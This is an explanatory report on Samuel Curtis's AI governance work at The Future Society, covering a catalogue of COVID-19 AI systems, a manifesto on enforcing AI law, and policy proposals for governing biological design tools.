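# Samuel Curtis and his AI governance work at The Future Society

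## Education and first AI projects, up to 2022

Samuel Curtis trained in biochemistry and global affairs, and became an Associate in AI Governance at The Future Society (TFS), a nonprofit that works on AI policy. He has co-written work on AI systems used against COVID-19, AI in law enforcement, international AI institutions, and the governance of AI tools for biology.

The Future Society (TFS) works entirely on AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, institutions and practices that steer how AI is built and used. Its *Press Room* page describes it as an independent nonprofit based in the US and Europe and sorts its work into international AI governance, European AI governance and AI security policy. According to InfluenceWatch, a reference site on nonprofits, TFS began in 2014 as an incubator at the Harvard Kennedy School of Government. Nicolas Miailhe co-founded it there and, according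 to his staff biography, *Nicolas Miailhe*, ran it as chief executive until December 2023. A colleague's profile, *Frank Ryan*, on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives some idea of an associate's work by describing research and advice that support the United Nations, the European Union and several US government departments. In Curtis's earliest known projects at TFS, a team likewise carried out a task set by an outside body.

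Curtis earned a BA in biochemistry, biophysics and molecular biology at Whitman College in Washington State, and an MSc in global affairs at Tsinghua University in Beijing as a Schwarzman Scholar. The scholarship funds a one-year master's degree at Tsinghua for students from China and abroad. These details come from *Samuel Curtis*, a two-sentence biography from the Federation of American Scientists. It gives no dates, but it names The Future Society (TFS) as his employer, which links him, rather than someone else with this common name, to the projects that follow. His reasons for moving from biochemistry into AI policy are not on record, although his first degree was directly relevant to a paper he later co-wrote on AI tools for biology.

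### The 2020 catalogue

Curtis's earliest dated work at TFS is from late 2020, for the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental body for expert work on AI that started that June. GPAI formed a subgroup on AI and pandemic response that summer, and in late September the subgroup opened a tender for a partner to map new AI projects related to COVID-19. TFS won the tender, started in early October and had to report by early December. The resulting report, GPAI's *Responsible AI in Pandemic Response* (2020), credits Curtis as Lead Analyst, Sacha Alanoca as project manager and Miailhe as research director.

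The team surveyed members of the subgroup about projects they knew of, and TFS analysts searched websites, papers and press coverage for more. By 23 November they had 93 initiatives: 65 AI tools and applications, 19 platforms for speeding up or crowdsourcing research, eight ethical or policy frameworks and one governance mechanism. Sixty of the 93 were in what the team called the societal domain, which included epidemic forecasting, misinformation and logistics. Of the rest, 18 were clinical and 15 biological.

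Those figures are no census of AI in the pandemic, and the team said as much. With two months to work in, it leaned towards projects that were easy to see, that its own people already knew, or that had web pages in languages they could read. New Zealand came out among the four best-represented countries, alongside the United States, China and India, and the team put part of that pattern down to who sat on the subgroup. (On China the text contradicts itself, since another passage has the country contributing very few entries.)

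Assessors from AI policy and medicine then scored the 84 tools and platforms from 1 to 5 on two criteria: relevance, and a combined measure of availability, adoption and feasibility. The team kept the 30 best and added six more to fill gaps in coverage. It then gathered further evidence on these 36 from desk research, questionnaires and interviews with project leaders. During testing, the team dropped two planned criteria, compliance in data handling and alignment with the OECD's AI principles, because many projects were too new or disclosed too little to be judged on them. This was a real loss for an exercise about *responsible* AI. The shortlist included CAIAC, a platform that TFS ran with Stanford, UNESCO and others. The team disclosed this and cited CAIAC as an example of promising collaboration.

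In the interviews, makers of AI tools for reading CT scans complained that each retraining on new data needed approval from the US Food and Drug Administration, which could take a month, while data on the new virus changed constantly. COVI, a Canadian contact-tracing app, used machine learning to estimate each user's risk. To do so, it collected more sensitive data than most rivals, and fewer people accepted the app. The team recommended a global framework for governing health data, a central portal for research, work on public acceptance of AI tools and vaccines, and small task forces for urgent problems.

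### The survey and the living repository

The portal and the task forces led to Curtis's next project. In June 2021 the subgroup set up "AI-Powered Immediate Response to Pandemics" under Michael O'Sullivan of the University of Auckland and Paul Suetens of KU Leuven. A call for proposals, announced in *GPAI's AI and Pandemic Response Working Group work in 2021* (2021), closed on 18 June, and the subgroup again chose TFS. TFS was to turn the old catalogue into a "living repository", an open dataset kept up to date, and to help find one to three systems that the Partnership could support. According to the Global Partnership on AI's *Pandemic resilience* page, the project was deliberately short because its main purpose was to help in the pandemic then under way.

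TFS surveyed developers directly. On 26 July 2021, Curtis, Adriana Bora, Rui Wang and Miailhe published *Survey: classifying AI systems used in response to the COVID-19 pandemic* on OECD.AI, the OECD's AI policy site. They asked anyone who had built or repurposed an AI system for the pandemic to spend 15 to 25 minutes describing it by 2 August.

The questions came from a draft OECD framework for classifying AI systems, and much of the article defends the idea of classification. The four authors argued that people who deal with AI lack a common language. In their view, companies talk about a product's scale and uses but leave out the data and the model, while academics describe the model in minute detail and jargon but say little about what happens once somebody uses it. They argued that a fixed set of questions would make both groups cover the same ground, and that classification had already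 helped biologists, who sort proteins into classes and living things into kingdoms. The OECD also stood to benefit, because it was consulting the public on the draft and needed real systems to test it on.

Desk research and survey answers together yielded 66 systems, the subgroup reported in the Global Partnership on AI's *AI and Pandemic Response Working Group* (2021). It did not say how many came from each source, so the contribution of the one-week survey is unclear. TFS and the project committee then supplemented the OECD's criteria with a second set that paid more attention to impact. These covered what a system was for, who made it, whom it served and where, and which population its data described. The committee, not TFS, judged how easily each system could grow and how much it could do against COVID-19 or a later pandemic, reduced the 66 to 26, and picked 11 of those as first candidates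 for partnership. Among the 11 were a detector of COVID-19 in chest scans, a model of the effect of mask-wearing, and a tool that showed how full US hospitals were and suggested where to transfer patients.

### AlphaFold as a worked entry

For example, the 2020 catalogue put AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, in the category of AI tools and applications and in the biological domain. Within that domain, it belonged to the "biological research" cluster and was the only shortlisted system in the subcluster for protein structure and binding. A protein's shape largely determines what it does, so a good prediction for a viral protein can help researchers develop drugs that target it. The analysts gave AlphaFold credit for open science because DeepMind had published predicted structures for several little-studied proteins of the virus. They also noted as a weakness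 that AlphaFold was trained mainly on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of known structures that held few data on proteins associated with the virus.

The OECD draft asked different questions, under four dimensions. For AlphaFold the answers run roughly as follows:

- **Context:** the users are researchers in biology and drug discovery, who can test a prediction in the laboratory or ignore it.
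- **Data and input:** the system trains on structures that scientists have deposited in the archive, and takes a protein's amino acid sequence as input.
- **AI model:** a neural network that learns from those known structures.
- **Task and output:** a prediction of the distances and angles between pairs of amino acids, from which a three-dimensional shape can be built.

The subgroup's 2021 summary of its 11 candidates begins with a system trained to predict those same distances and angles. The summary gives no names, but the description fits AlphaFold, so AlphaFold probably passed both rounds of selection.

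A health ministry would learn a good deal about what AlphaFold is from those four answers, but not whether the predicted structures had helped anyone find a drug.

### What Curtis and Miailhe concluded

That limit is central to the first conclusion in *Three takeaways from classifying AI systems designed to fight the COVID-19 pandemic*, Curtis and Miailhe's (2022) write-up of the project, published on OECD.AI in April 2022. They called classification frameworks the bedrock of AI governance, because audits, standards and laws all need agreed terms for the things they cover. But they wrote that a framework broad enough to fit every AI system will miss what a particular user wants to know. To study real-world impact, they had needed the second set of criteria, which recorded how a system performed and what had hindered its use.

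Their second conclusion was that a measurement tool needs constant revision, because people's decisions about what to measure and how carry values and assumptions, and a tool can end up measuring something other than what it is meant to measure. The project provided little evidence for this. The team found the OECD framework reliable overall and reported a few places for improvement, without specifying them in the article. By then the OECD had published its final version, the *OECD Framework for Classifying AI Systems* (2022), which has five dimensions, with "People & Planet" and "Economic Context" replacing the draft's single context dimension. It is unknown whether TFS's comments contributed to this change.

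The third conclusion is the best supported. Curtis and Miailhe reported that they often could not find the information they wanted about a system, and that what was available depended on who had built it. Academic groups published technical details but rarely discussed deployment, while companies did the reverse and sometimes exaggerated or made false claims. Curtis and Miailhe saw no reason for this to improve while developers had nothing to gain from reporting, so they called for new rules, from binding law to self-regulation. As examples, they cited the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, which would require technical documentation and monitoring for high-risk systems, and a US bill that would let the Federal Trade Commission set up a public repository of automated decision systems.

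The authors gave no count of how many of the repository's 66 entries had missing fields. They had also described the same split between companies and academics in July 2021, before most of the classifying was done, so the work partly confirmed what they already expected. But the 2020 team had run into the same problem, and some project leaders had told it in interviews that they held back details to protect their intellectual property. Two rounds of searching with the same result make a fair case that voluntary disclosure left large gaps, but provide less evidence about which remedy would close them.

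### What became of the repository

The subgroup that had ordered the work merged into the Partnership's working group on responsible AI in February 2022. The repository was still a shared spreadsheet. In November 2022, the working group said in the Global Partnership on AI's *Responsible AI Working Group Report* that a live online version was on its way. That version later opened to submissions from developers, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Global Health* by CEIMIA, the Montreal centre that supports the Partnership's experts.

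The plan to back one to three promising systems changed. Many entries were models of non-pharmaceutical interventions, such as masks, testing and border controls. The project committee invited the teams behind them to a workshop, where five modelling groups agreed to collaborate. *Pandemic Resilience Developing an AI-calibrated ensemble of models to inform decision making* (2025) describes the outcome. The teams, recruited through the repository, put their models into a common format and combined them. They used a genetic algorithm, a search method that keeps and recombines the best of many trial settings, to fit the ensemble to data from different places. The ensemble estimates how a given set of measures would affect the spread of infection and the economy.

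The repository led to modelling work, but not soon enough to be the "immediate response" in the project's name. The modelling ran from June 2022 to October 2023, and the World Health Organization declared the COVID-19 emergency over in May 2023, before it ended. Curtis appears to have had no part in the modelling. CEIMIA lists him, Bora, Wang and Miailhe among the collaborators on the first phase, which built the directory, but for the second phase it lists TFS without naming any of the four.

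## Work on law and international AI institutions, 2022 to 2024

After calling for disclosure rules with Miailhe in April 2022, Curtis turned to enforcement in his next known project. In October 2022, a group of experts from both sides of the Atlantic published *A Manifesto on Enforcing Law in the Age of "Artificial Intelligence"*, a set of ten recommendations. The host's announcement, John Cabot University's *A Manifesto on Enforcing Law in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), lists Curtis, under his TFS title, among the "Group Members and Supporting Editors".

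### How the group wrote the manifesto

The experts called themselves the Transatlantic Reflection Group and focused on AI's effects on democracy and the rule of law. Paul Nemitz, an adviser in the European Commission's justice department, founded the group in 2021 with Konstantinos Karachalios, who directed standards work at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), and Nicolas Economou, who chaired TFS's law and society initiative. Nemitz (2021) writes in *Democracy through law* that the effort began with a conversation he had with Karachalios.

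The Transatlantic Reflection Group's first text, *A Manifesto in Defense of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (2021), came out on 14 June. It addressed how democracies make law for AI, which already influenced how people work, buy, communicate and meet. In 2022, the group turned to how laws are enforced after they pass. The members held seven virtual meetings from June to September and redrafted the text in writing between them, according to the Carnegie Council's *A Manifesto on Enforcing Law in the Age of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2022). They reached a final consensus on 8 and 9 October, presented the result in Rome on 10 October, and invited anyone who agreed with it to sign.

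Fourteen people contributed. Nemitz, Miailhe and Francesco Lapenta of John Cabot University coordinated the work. The other eleven included Curtis, the Georgetown law professor Julie Cohen and the ethicist Wendell Wallach. Three contributors were from TFS: Curtis, Miailhe and Niki Iliadis, its director for AI and the rule of law.

The consensus text doesn't show who wrote what. Curtis could presumably accept all ten recommendations, but there is no evidence that he proposed any of them. It is also unclear whether he travelled to Rome. He is not on the university's list of symposium participants, but neither are any of the other contributors.

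### The ten recommendations

Although the group had moved on to enforcement, three of its recommendations still concern the rules themselves. The members wanted governments to turn international agreements on AI into national laws and standards, to create new laws and governance mechanisms, and to prohibit uses of AI that violate fundamental human rights. These recommendations are understandable because in October 2022 the EU's AI Act was still a proposal and there was little AI-specific law to enforce.

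Three other recommendations would give authorities the means to check compliance: technical standards with benchmarks and certification, more capacity across institutions, and AI tools that help enforce regulatory law. On access and scrutiny, the group asked for the public interest to prevail over intellectual property claims, for a transatlantic observatory for AI incidents, and for a real role in oversight for academia, civil society and the public. The remaining recommendation is to sanction companies and executives.

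The observatory, the intellectual property rule and the sanctions would probably change the most for a company, and they partly conflict. For example, suppose a US company trains a language model, a German software firm adapts it into a tool for screening job applicants, and a Spanish retailer uses the tool. The tool turns out to reject older applicants, and an employer in Ohio has just bought it too.

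### An observatory for AI incidents

An employer in Ohio has no good way of finding out about an AI failure in Spain. News of such failures still comes mainly from journalists, social media and lawsuits, according to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026). It summarises a closed discussion among 36 experts from 12 countries in December 2025. Its recommendations drew notable support in that discussion but do not represent a consensus.

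An observatory would collect reports from both sides of the Atlantic. If the Spanish complaints and a few from Ohio arrived in the same format, an analyst could see that they involved the same tool and warn its other users. The group also intended the observatory to help hold the developers and deployers of AI systems accountable.

That second purpose is the main difficulty. The companies know most about what went wrong, but reporting an incident risks damage to their reputation, lawsuits and attention from regulators. The experts in 2025 thought that punitive regimes discourage disclosure altogether, that purely mandatory reporting tends to produce poor reports filed just to comply, and that companies leave out serious harms when reporting is purely voluntary. One of their proposals was a trusted intermediary, modelled on the cybersecurity industry's information-sharing centres, that would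 pass on anonymised or aggregated reports so that companies could learn from each other without legal risk. This would help the employer in Ohio but would not hold the German firm accountable.

A compromise from the same discussion seems more workable. It combines a legal duty to report severe incidents with a voluntary channel for near misses. Even then, the two sides would have to agree on what an incident is. Some definitions cover only proven harm, while others include near misses and hazards. Some leave out deliberate misuse of a system that works as intended, such as fraud with deepfakes. If an observatory merged data collected under different definitions, its totals would mean very little.

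Unpredictable US policy is another barrier to closer cooperation on AI, according to Calcara's Atlantic Council issue brief *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026).

By 2026 several parts of such a system existed, but apparently not the observatory itself. The OECD monitors incidents and has a common reporting framework for them. *Facing the stakes of AI together*, an article on OECD.AI, says this monitoring shows incidents and hazards becoming more frequent and more complex. In the US, California's SB 53 includes incident reporting for developers of the most advanced models, and New York's RAISE Act has reporting requirements. As of December 2025, the country had no centralised database, and TFS was calling for one. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) compares the proposal with the federal systems that already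 track aviation incidents and medical device failures.

The international links are weaker still. Gomez, Ball and colleagues found no operational criteria for deciding when a country should take an incident to other governments, and proposed their own in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026). In a report from the same spring, TFS judged existing cross-border mechanisms inadequate, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure* (2026). So TFS was still arguing for much the same thing more than three years after the manifesto.

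### Public interest and intellectual property

Suppose a Spanish regulator asks why the tool rejects older applicants. The German firm replies that its method is a trade secret, and the US company says the same about its training data. Curtis's team had encountered a mild form of this problem in its 2020 interviews about COVID-19 systems.

The Future Society explains that confidentiality clauses also typically stop companies like these from looking at each other's data. The developer knows how the model behaves in tests but never sees the rejected applicants, while the retailer, which does see them, knows nothing about the model. After an incident, none of the companies can tell whether the fault lay in the original model, the adaptation or the retailer's use of the tool, so each can plausibly blame the others.

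The group answered that the public interest should take priority over intellectual property claims when the two conflict. In this case, the regulator would get the documents, and the firms could not withhold them by claiming trade secrets.

But almost any request for information serves some public interest. If every request overrode trade secret protection, a company could lose control of a model it had spent heavily to train, and rivals or attackers could learn how it works. The rule therefore needs limits on who may ask, for what purpose, and what they may do with the answer.

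One way to set those limits is to separate disclosure to a regulator from disclosure to the public. In 2025, the experts suggested this for the most powerful systems. Developers would document even the models they use only internally, and regulators would see the records under confidentiality protections. The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach. Providers of high-risk systems must register them in a public database and keep technical documentation on their design, training data and evaluation. Article 78 requires authorities that obtain confidential information to protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.

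This rule is weaker than the group's, but probably better for regulators. It does less for the rejected applicant, who may need the same evidence to bring a claim. Documentation of this kind also describes a system as its maker designed it, while the harm in the example may come from the German firm's changes or from the way the retailer used the tool.

### Sanctions on companies and executives

Someone must still decide who pays after the facts are known. In most jurisdictions, a person claiming damages must prove that a particular party was negligent. In the hiring case, all three companies may have acted with reasonable care and still produced an unfair result together.

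The group recommended sanctions for corporations and executives that violate laws or use AI to undermine the rule of law. Executives are usually included because a large company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business, while a director who faces a personal penalty has a stronger motive to ask questions before a launch. Sanctions for undermining the rule of law are harder to apply. Punishing conduct that no statute forbids would itself violate the rule of law, so legislators would first have to define the offence.

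The International Center for Law & Economics, a US research organisation, objects to EU technology regulation on trade grounds. Its *Spotlight* (2025) lists the AI Act among the EU measures it regards as significant barriers to US exports and investment. On this view, heavy penalties under European law fall largely on American firms. That is a reason to expect resistance from Washington, but it doesn't show that companies that break the law should go unpunished.

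The conflict with the observatory is more serious. An executive who could be personally liable for an incident has a strong reason to keep quiet about it, so the harder governments punish incidents, the fewer reports an observatory is likely to get. Regulators could reduce the conflict by punishing concealment more heavily than the failure itself. They could also make liability strict, so that victims would not have to prove fault. The Future Society lists strict liability as an option for serious incidents where fault is impractical to prove.

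By 2026 the EU had gone further on fines than on compensation. Under Article 99 of the AI Act, a company that uses AI in a prohibited way can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act itself has no separate penalty for executives. In early 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts presume that a company's fault had caused the harm.

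American states have passed their own AI laws while there is no comprehensive federal law. Illinois was the first to require independent safety audits, according to a summary of a June 2026 conference by the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2026). The summary also mentions an executive order by President Trump that aims to override state AI laws and cut funding to states that resist.

### The Athens Roundtable

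The group took its manifesto to the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law, an annual forum for people who write AI rules and those who apply them, including judges. TFS and ELONtech, a European network of lawyers and researchers, founded the forum in 2019 under the auspices of the Greek presidency. By late 2022, by its own account, the Roundtable had brought together more than 3,600 people from 120 countries. Its working groups had also produced an online course on AI and the rule of law, started a programme on AI benchmarks, and contributed the manifesto.

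The forum's fourth edition took place online and at the European Parliament in Brussels on 1 and 2 December 2022. On the first day, after a panel on how to make the AI Act enforceable, Lapenta questioned Nemitz and Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, a commissioner at the US Federal Trade Commission, in a shorter, 20-minute session on the manifesto. Curtis does not appear among the speakers and moderators on the two-day agenda, or in the list of the steering committee and leadership.

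Iliadis appears in that list. She oversees the Roundtable and leads TFS's work on international AI governance, according to The Future Society's *Niki Iliadis*. Before that, she managed a cross-party group in the UK Parliament that gathered evidence on AI's economic and social effects. She is Curtis's clearest link to the forum because they both worked on the manifesto.

The fifth edition met in Washington on 30 November and 1 December 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT, and dealt with foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind such products. Five members of Congress took part. GW Today's *Athens Roundtable on AI and Rule of Law Spotlights Ethical, Legislative Issues* (2023) reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal warned against repeating the failure to regulate social media, and that Senator Brian Schatz wanted basic principles that would outlast the current technology.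 The members of Congress were arguing for passing a law, whereas the speakers in Brussels had discussed how to enforce one that the EU was still negotiating.

Neither that article nor the press release *The Fifth Edition of The Athens Roundtable to Take Place in Washington* (2023) mentions Curtis among the speakers. He is also missing from the selection of speakers in The Future Society's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026), which covers the December 2025 edition in London. As a TFS associate he may well have helped prepare some of these meetings, but his documented contribution to the Roundtable is the manifesto.

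### International institutions and the AI summits

TFS also worked on the design of international AI bodies, though Curtis's role in that work is hard to find. Nicolas Moës, Yolanda Lannquist, Iliadis and Miailhe wrote TFS's chapter on institutional design principles in WFEO-CEIT's *Safety and Global Governance of Generative AI Report* (2024), a collection of essays from an engineering federation and a science association in Shenzhen.

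Curtis has made no known statement on the AI summits, the intergovernmental meetings that began at Bletchley Park in the UK in November 2023. The Future Society was heavily involved in them. It ran the official consultation for the Paris summit of February 2025, which reached 10,000 citizens and more than 200 experts and produced five priority areas for AI governance. It sums up the consultation's message as a call for "constructive vigilance".

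*Weaving a Safety Net*, another TFS report, examines how the network of national AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, could be organised and how it could fit in with other international bodies. TFS also joined a consortium run by the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The institutes are directly relevant to the manifesto's call for more capacity to enforce the law. Governments set them up to give technical support, and AI companies voluntarily let them test models before release. The experts at the 2025 Roundtable thought that an institute that could also punish companies might lose that access, while the regulators with the power to punish often lack the expertise to use it well. They proposed leaving enforcement with the regulators and setting up formal channels for them to draw on the institutes' knowledge.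 In the hiring case, the Spanish regulator could then ask an institute to test the tool, but would itself decide whether to impose a fine.

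## Governing AI tools for biology, and later roles, 2023 to 2026

In November 2023, Curtis returned to a kind of AI system he had helped catalogue in 2020. He co-wrote *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023), which examines how governments could make tools such as AlphaFold harder to misuse without slowing the science that depends on them.

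Curtis and four co-authors wrote the paper for a workshop on regulation at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Four of the five contributed equally and put their names in random order: Richard Moulange of the Centre for the Governance of AI, Tessa Alexanian of the Council on Strategic Risks, Max Langenkamp of SecureDNA, and Curtis, still at TFS. The fifth was Morgan Livingston, also of the Centre for the Governance of AI. The paper doesn't show who wrote which part.

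A biological design tool is an AI system trained on biological data that helps design proteins or other biological agents. The paper counts AlphaFold2 among them, along with RFdiffusion, which designs new proteins. Such tools are dual-use, meaning they can be used for good or harm. An accurate prediction saves laboratory work for a vaccine developer and would do the same for someone who wanted to cause harm.

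The authors knew of no public case of anyone using such a tool to cause harm. They expected the danger to come first from people with money and expertise, such as those in state weapons programmes, and to spread as the tools became easier to use. A year later, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review that cites their paper, called the evidence on AI and biological risk nascent and often speculative.

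### Four obstacles to regulation

In 2023, legislators focused mostly on large language models and the few companies that build them. Moulange and colleagues argued that rules written for those models would work badly for biological design tools.

Regulators can't easily tell a harmful tool from a permissible one. US policy on dual-use biological research avoids a similar problem by listing types of experiment that need extra review, whatever technology the scientist uses. The authors thought this policy could be a model, though researchers disputed it and the government was revising it. They called for a precise definition of a "biological design tool of concern" but did not offer one.

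Low training compute is another obstacle. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It is a convenient measure for language models because more compute has generally meant more capability, and few companies can afford the chips needed for large training runs. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required developers to report to the government if they used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, or more than 10^23 if they trained it mainly on biological sequence data.

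The paper compared the lower figure with RoseTTAFold, a popular open-source tool that predicts protein structures. Its developers trained it for four weeks on eight V100 chips. Multiplying the number of chips by the running time and the speed of each chip, and assuming the chips ran at 62% of their maximum speed, the paper estimated that training took at most 3.7 × 10^20 FLOP. Google Cloud was then charging about $1,267 a month per chip, so the same run would have cost about $10,000, while GPT-4 reportedly cost $63 million to train.

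The gap between RoseTTAFold and the reporting threshold is then:

10^23 ÷ (3.7 × 10^20) ≈ 270

The paper describes this gap as three orders of magnitude, although a factor of 270 is closer to two and a half. The rounding doesn't affect the argument. The same eight chips would have to run for about 21 years, at a cost of roughly $2.7 million, to reach the threshold. Even if the estimate were ten times too low, RoseTTAFold would be well under the threshold.

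A government could lower the threshold, but one of 10^20 FLOP would cover many cheap academic projects, most of them presumably harmless, and the regulator still wouldn't know what any of the models could do. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025), a paper for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), gives a better example of this problem than RoseTTAFold. AlphaFold3 took 1.38 × 10^23 FLOP to train, just over the order's threshold, while RFdiffusion took 2.14 × 10^20. Yet RFdiffusion creates proteins that don't exist in nature, which Rivera considers potentially more hazardous than predicting structures. The order referred to sequence data, so it is debatable whether it would have covered a model trained mainly on protein structures. Rivera also points to GEMME, a small, simple model that ranked tenth of 72 in a benchmark on predicting the effects of mutations,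 ahead of some much larger models.

The third obstacle is that the developers are scattered and often non-commercial. The White House initially needed only seven companies for its voluntary commitments on AI, but biological design tools come from university laboratories and start-ups in many countries, so a regulator would spend more time and money checking compliance. Countries would also have to coordinate their laws, or development could shift to wherever the rules were weakest. Agreeing on even voluntary good practice takes longer with so many developers.

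Finally, many developers publish their code and model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. This lets other scientists check and improve a tool, but it also lets anyone remove its safeguards. The authors gave the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose safety filter a user could disable by deleting one line of code. In a more relevant case from Rivera, the developers of Evo, a model trained on genomes, left certain viral genomes out of its training data as a precaution. Soon after its release, somebody retrained it on genomes of that kind.

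Existing law doesn't fit open-source release well either. US export controls largely exempt published software and fundamental research, and nearly all open-source licences disclaim the developer's liability for misuse.

### The 25 measures

Moulange and colleagues responded with 25 possible measures in six areas. They described the measures as theoretical and in need of testing.

The six measures for responsible development are wider review of dual-use research, licences for high-risk models, more liability for developers, voluntary commitments, export controls, and norms about what to publish. The authors thought this area less promising overall because harmful tools are hard to tell from permissible ones. The three measures for risk assessment are tests for dangerous capabilities, attempts by friendly attackers to find flaws, and monitoring of how people use a tool. Under the transparency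 measures, developers would explain why a release is safe, share information with regulators, let users report problems, and mark AI-generated designs so that investigators could trace them.

Access management has six more measures. Some concern training data, which developers could filter or release only to people who sign an agreement. Others control who can use a tool, which inputs and outputs it allows, and who can order synthetic DNA. Cybersecurity covers databases, unreleased model weights and laboratory equipment. The last area, investing in resilience, has three measures for governments to fund: computing power for researchers, secure systems for sharing models, and countermeasures such as better outbreak detection.

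The authors picked seven of the 25 as particularly promising, judging them by feasibility and likely effect. One is structured access, which lets people use a model on somebody else's server without receiving its weights. Another is "know your customer" checks, which banks already carry out and which establish who a user is and whether they have a legitimate purpose. A third is nucleic acid synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check the orders they receive.

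| Measure | Who must act | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Developers, independent testers or governments | Still possible, but too late to withhold the model |
| Vulnerability reporting | Developers, possibly under a legal duty | Users can report flaws, but nobody can recall the copies |
| Structured access | Developers, with public support for small laboratories | Fails |
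| Know your customer | Providers of models and datasets | Fails for the model |
| Nucleic acid synthesis screening | DNA synthesis companies, under regulation or pressure from customers | Still works |
| Securing laboratory equipment | Equipment makers and laboratories, with minimum standards from governments | Still works |
| Model-sharing infrastructure | Governments | Of little use for a model that anyone can download |

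Moulange and colleagues state that fully open weights are incompatible with structured access and customer checks and undermine many other measures. The other entries in the last column follow from how each measure works.

The two measures that still work after a tool is openly released apply when somebody tries to turn a digital design into physical material, so they don't require control of the tool. This makes them the most practical of the seven for a field with hundreds of developers and a strong open-source tradition. However, screening software may miss a dangerous order for a new design that doesn't resemble anything already known. Rivera therefore treats screening as one of the last checkpoints and wants other safeguards before it.

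### The burden on small laboratories

The obvious objection is that a university laboratory, unlike a large technology company, may have nobody to run a secure server, vet users or answer a regulator's questions. If the law requires all this anyway, the laboratory may stop releasing tools. The paper raised this problem and acknowledged that cloud hosting could be prohibitively expensive for small developers.

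They proposed that governments pay. A public body could host the tools securely, give researchers access, and supply ready-made tests and agreements. It could also offer researchers free computing power on condition that they follow good practice.

Curtis developed this idea on his own in "A Global Compute Cloud to Advance Safe Science and Innovation," a policy memo for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The memo appeared in FAS's *Bio x AI*, a collection of six on AI and biology, although FAS's press release of 12 December 2023, *The Biorevolution is Underway*, announced five. In the same collection, Moulange and Sophie Rose wrote about testing biological tools, and Alexanian wrote about screening in automated laboratories. FAS chose the ideas through a competition and spent seven weeks developing them with the authors.

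In the memo, Curtis argues that restricting access can make a tool less competitive, and that its developers may lose research opportunities, funding and even job security as a result. He proposes that the US government pay for a cloud where developers anywhere could host their tools. Public servants would manage it, keep it secure and watch for signs of misuse. Scientists who lacked computing power could apply for grants of time on it.

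Executive Order 14110 had already ordered a pilot of something similar, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), but the plan behind the pilot was to serve researchers based in the US. Curtis thought this would put off the people he wanted to attract. He cited Rosetta Commons, a consortium that develops protein design software and has more than 100 principal investigators on five continents. He wanted few, if any, geographic or political restrictions on access.

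The proposal deals with the cost of hosting, but scientists often want to retrain a tool on their own data, and Rivera points out that they need the weights for that. Laboratories abroad might also hesitate to depend on a cloud that American officials monitor and can shut them out of.

Rivera concluded in 2025 that controlled access was not the right safeguard for current tools, because nobody had defined the threats well enough to say which tools needed it or who should have access. Rivera still recommended public infrastructure at the Department of Energy's national laboratories, partly to have it ready for riskier models later. This is close to Curtis's proposal, except that Rivera did not argue for restricting access immediately.

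### Rosetta Commons and the comment to NIST

Curtis soon went to work with the scientists he had written about. In June 2024, after he had spent four years at TFS, Rosetta Commons (2024) introduced him as its first Biosecurity Fellow. The biography lists the same two degrees and his pandemic work for the Global Partnership on AI, so this is certainly the same person. According to the biography, he also researched the EU's AI Act at TFS and explored ways to test AI models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

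Curtis started the fellowship in May 2024, according to his own account (Rosetta Commons, 2025). FAS still listed his TFS title with the memo, so he probably left TFS between December 2023 and May 2024. He was therefore no longer on its staff when the Athens Roundtable met in London in December 2025.

The fellowship began with two questions from the 2023 paper. Curtis writes that he had wondered whether computing power indicates risk, and what the 10^23 threshold would mean for developers. He ran workshops, discussion groups and surveys to find out what scientists thought. He also attended a protein modelling course at Vanderbilt University and shadowed a postdoctoral researcher at Johns Hopkins.

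Halfway through, the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked for views on the safety of chemical and biological AI models. Curtis, Johnson and colleagues (2024) replied in December with *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI) on Safety Considerations*, based partly on those surveys and workshops. Curtis was the first of four signatories. The director of Rosetta Commons endorsed the comment, but it was not an official position of the consortium.

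The comment again calls compute a flawed proxy for dual-use potential. It also explains why testing these tools, one of the seven measures that Curtis and his co-authors had favoured in 2023, is difficult. Testers can check whether a language model refuses a harmful request because the wording may reveal what the user wants, but a string of amino acids doesn't. Withholding some predictions would also defeat the purpose of a structure predictor. A single test won't work for all the tools, since one takes a sequence and returns a shape while another does the reverse.

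Scientists' distrust is another difficulty. About half of those surveyed had come across at least one published article whose safety or security implications worried them. Respondents were divided on whether such concerns ever justify restrictions, and most did not believe the reasons developers gave for limiting access. Some suspected commercial motives, for example when Google DeepMind withheld the weights of AlphaMissense, a tool for predicting the effects of mutations. The respondents build or use these tools and have an interest in keeping them open, but a regulator would still need their cooperation.

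Unlike some other responses to NIST, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI Chem-Bio AI Model RFI* (2024) kept the 10^23 compute threshold as one of three ways to identify models of concern. The other two were the capabilities developers claim for a model and the use of highly sensitive biological data in training. This seems a reasonable compromise, because compute is easy to measure, and the small models a threshold misses matter less if regulators have other ways to find them.

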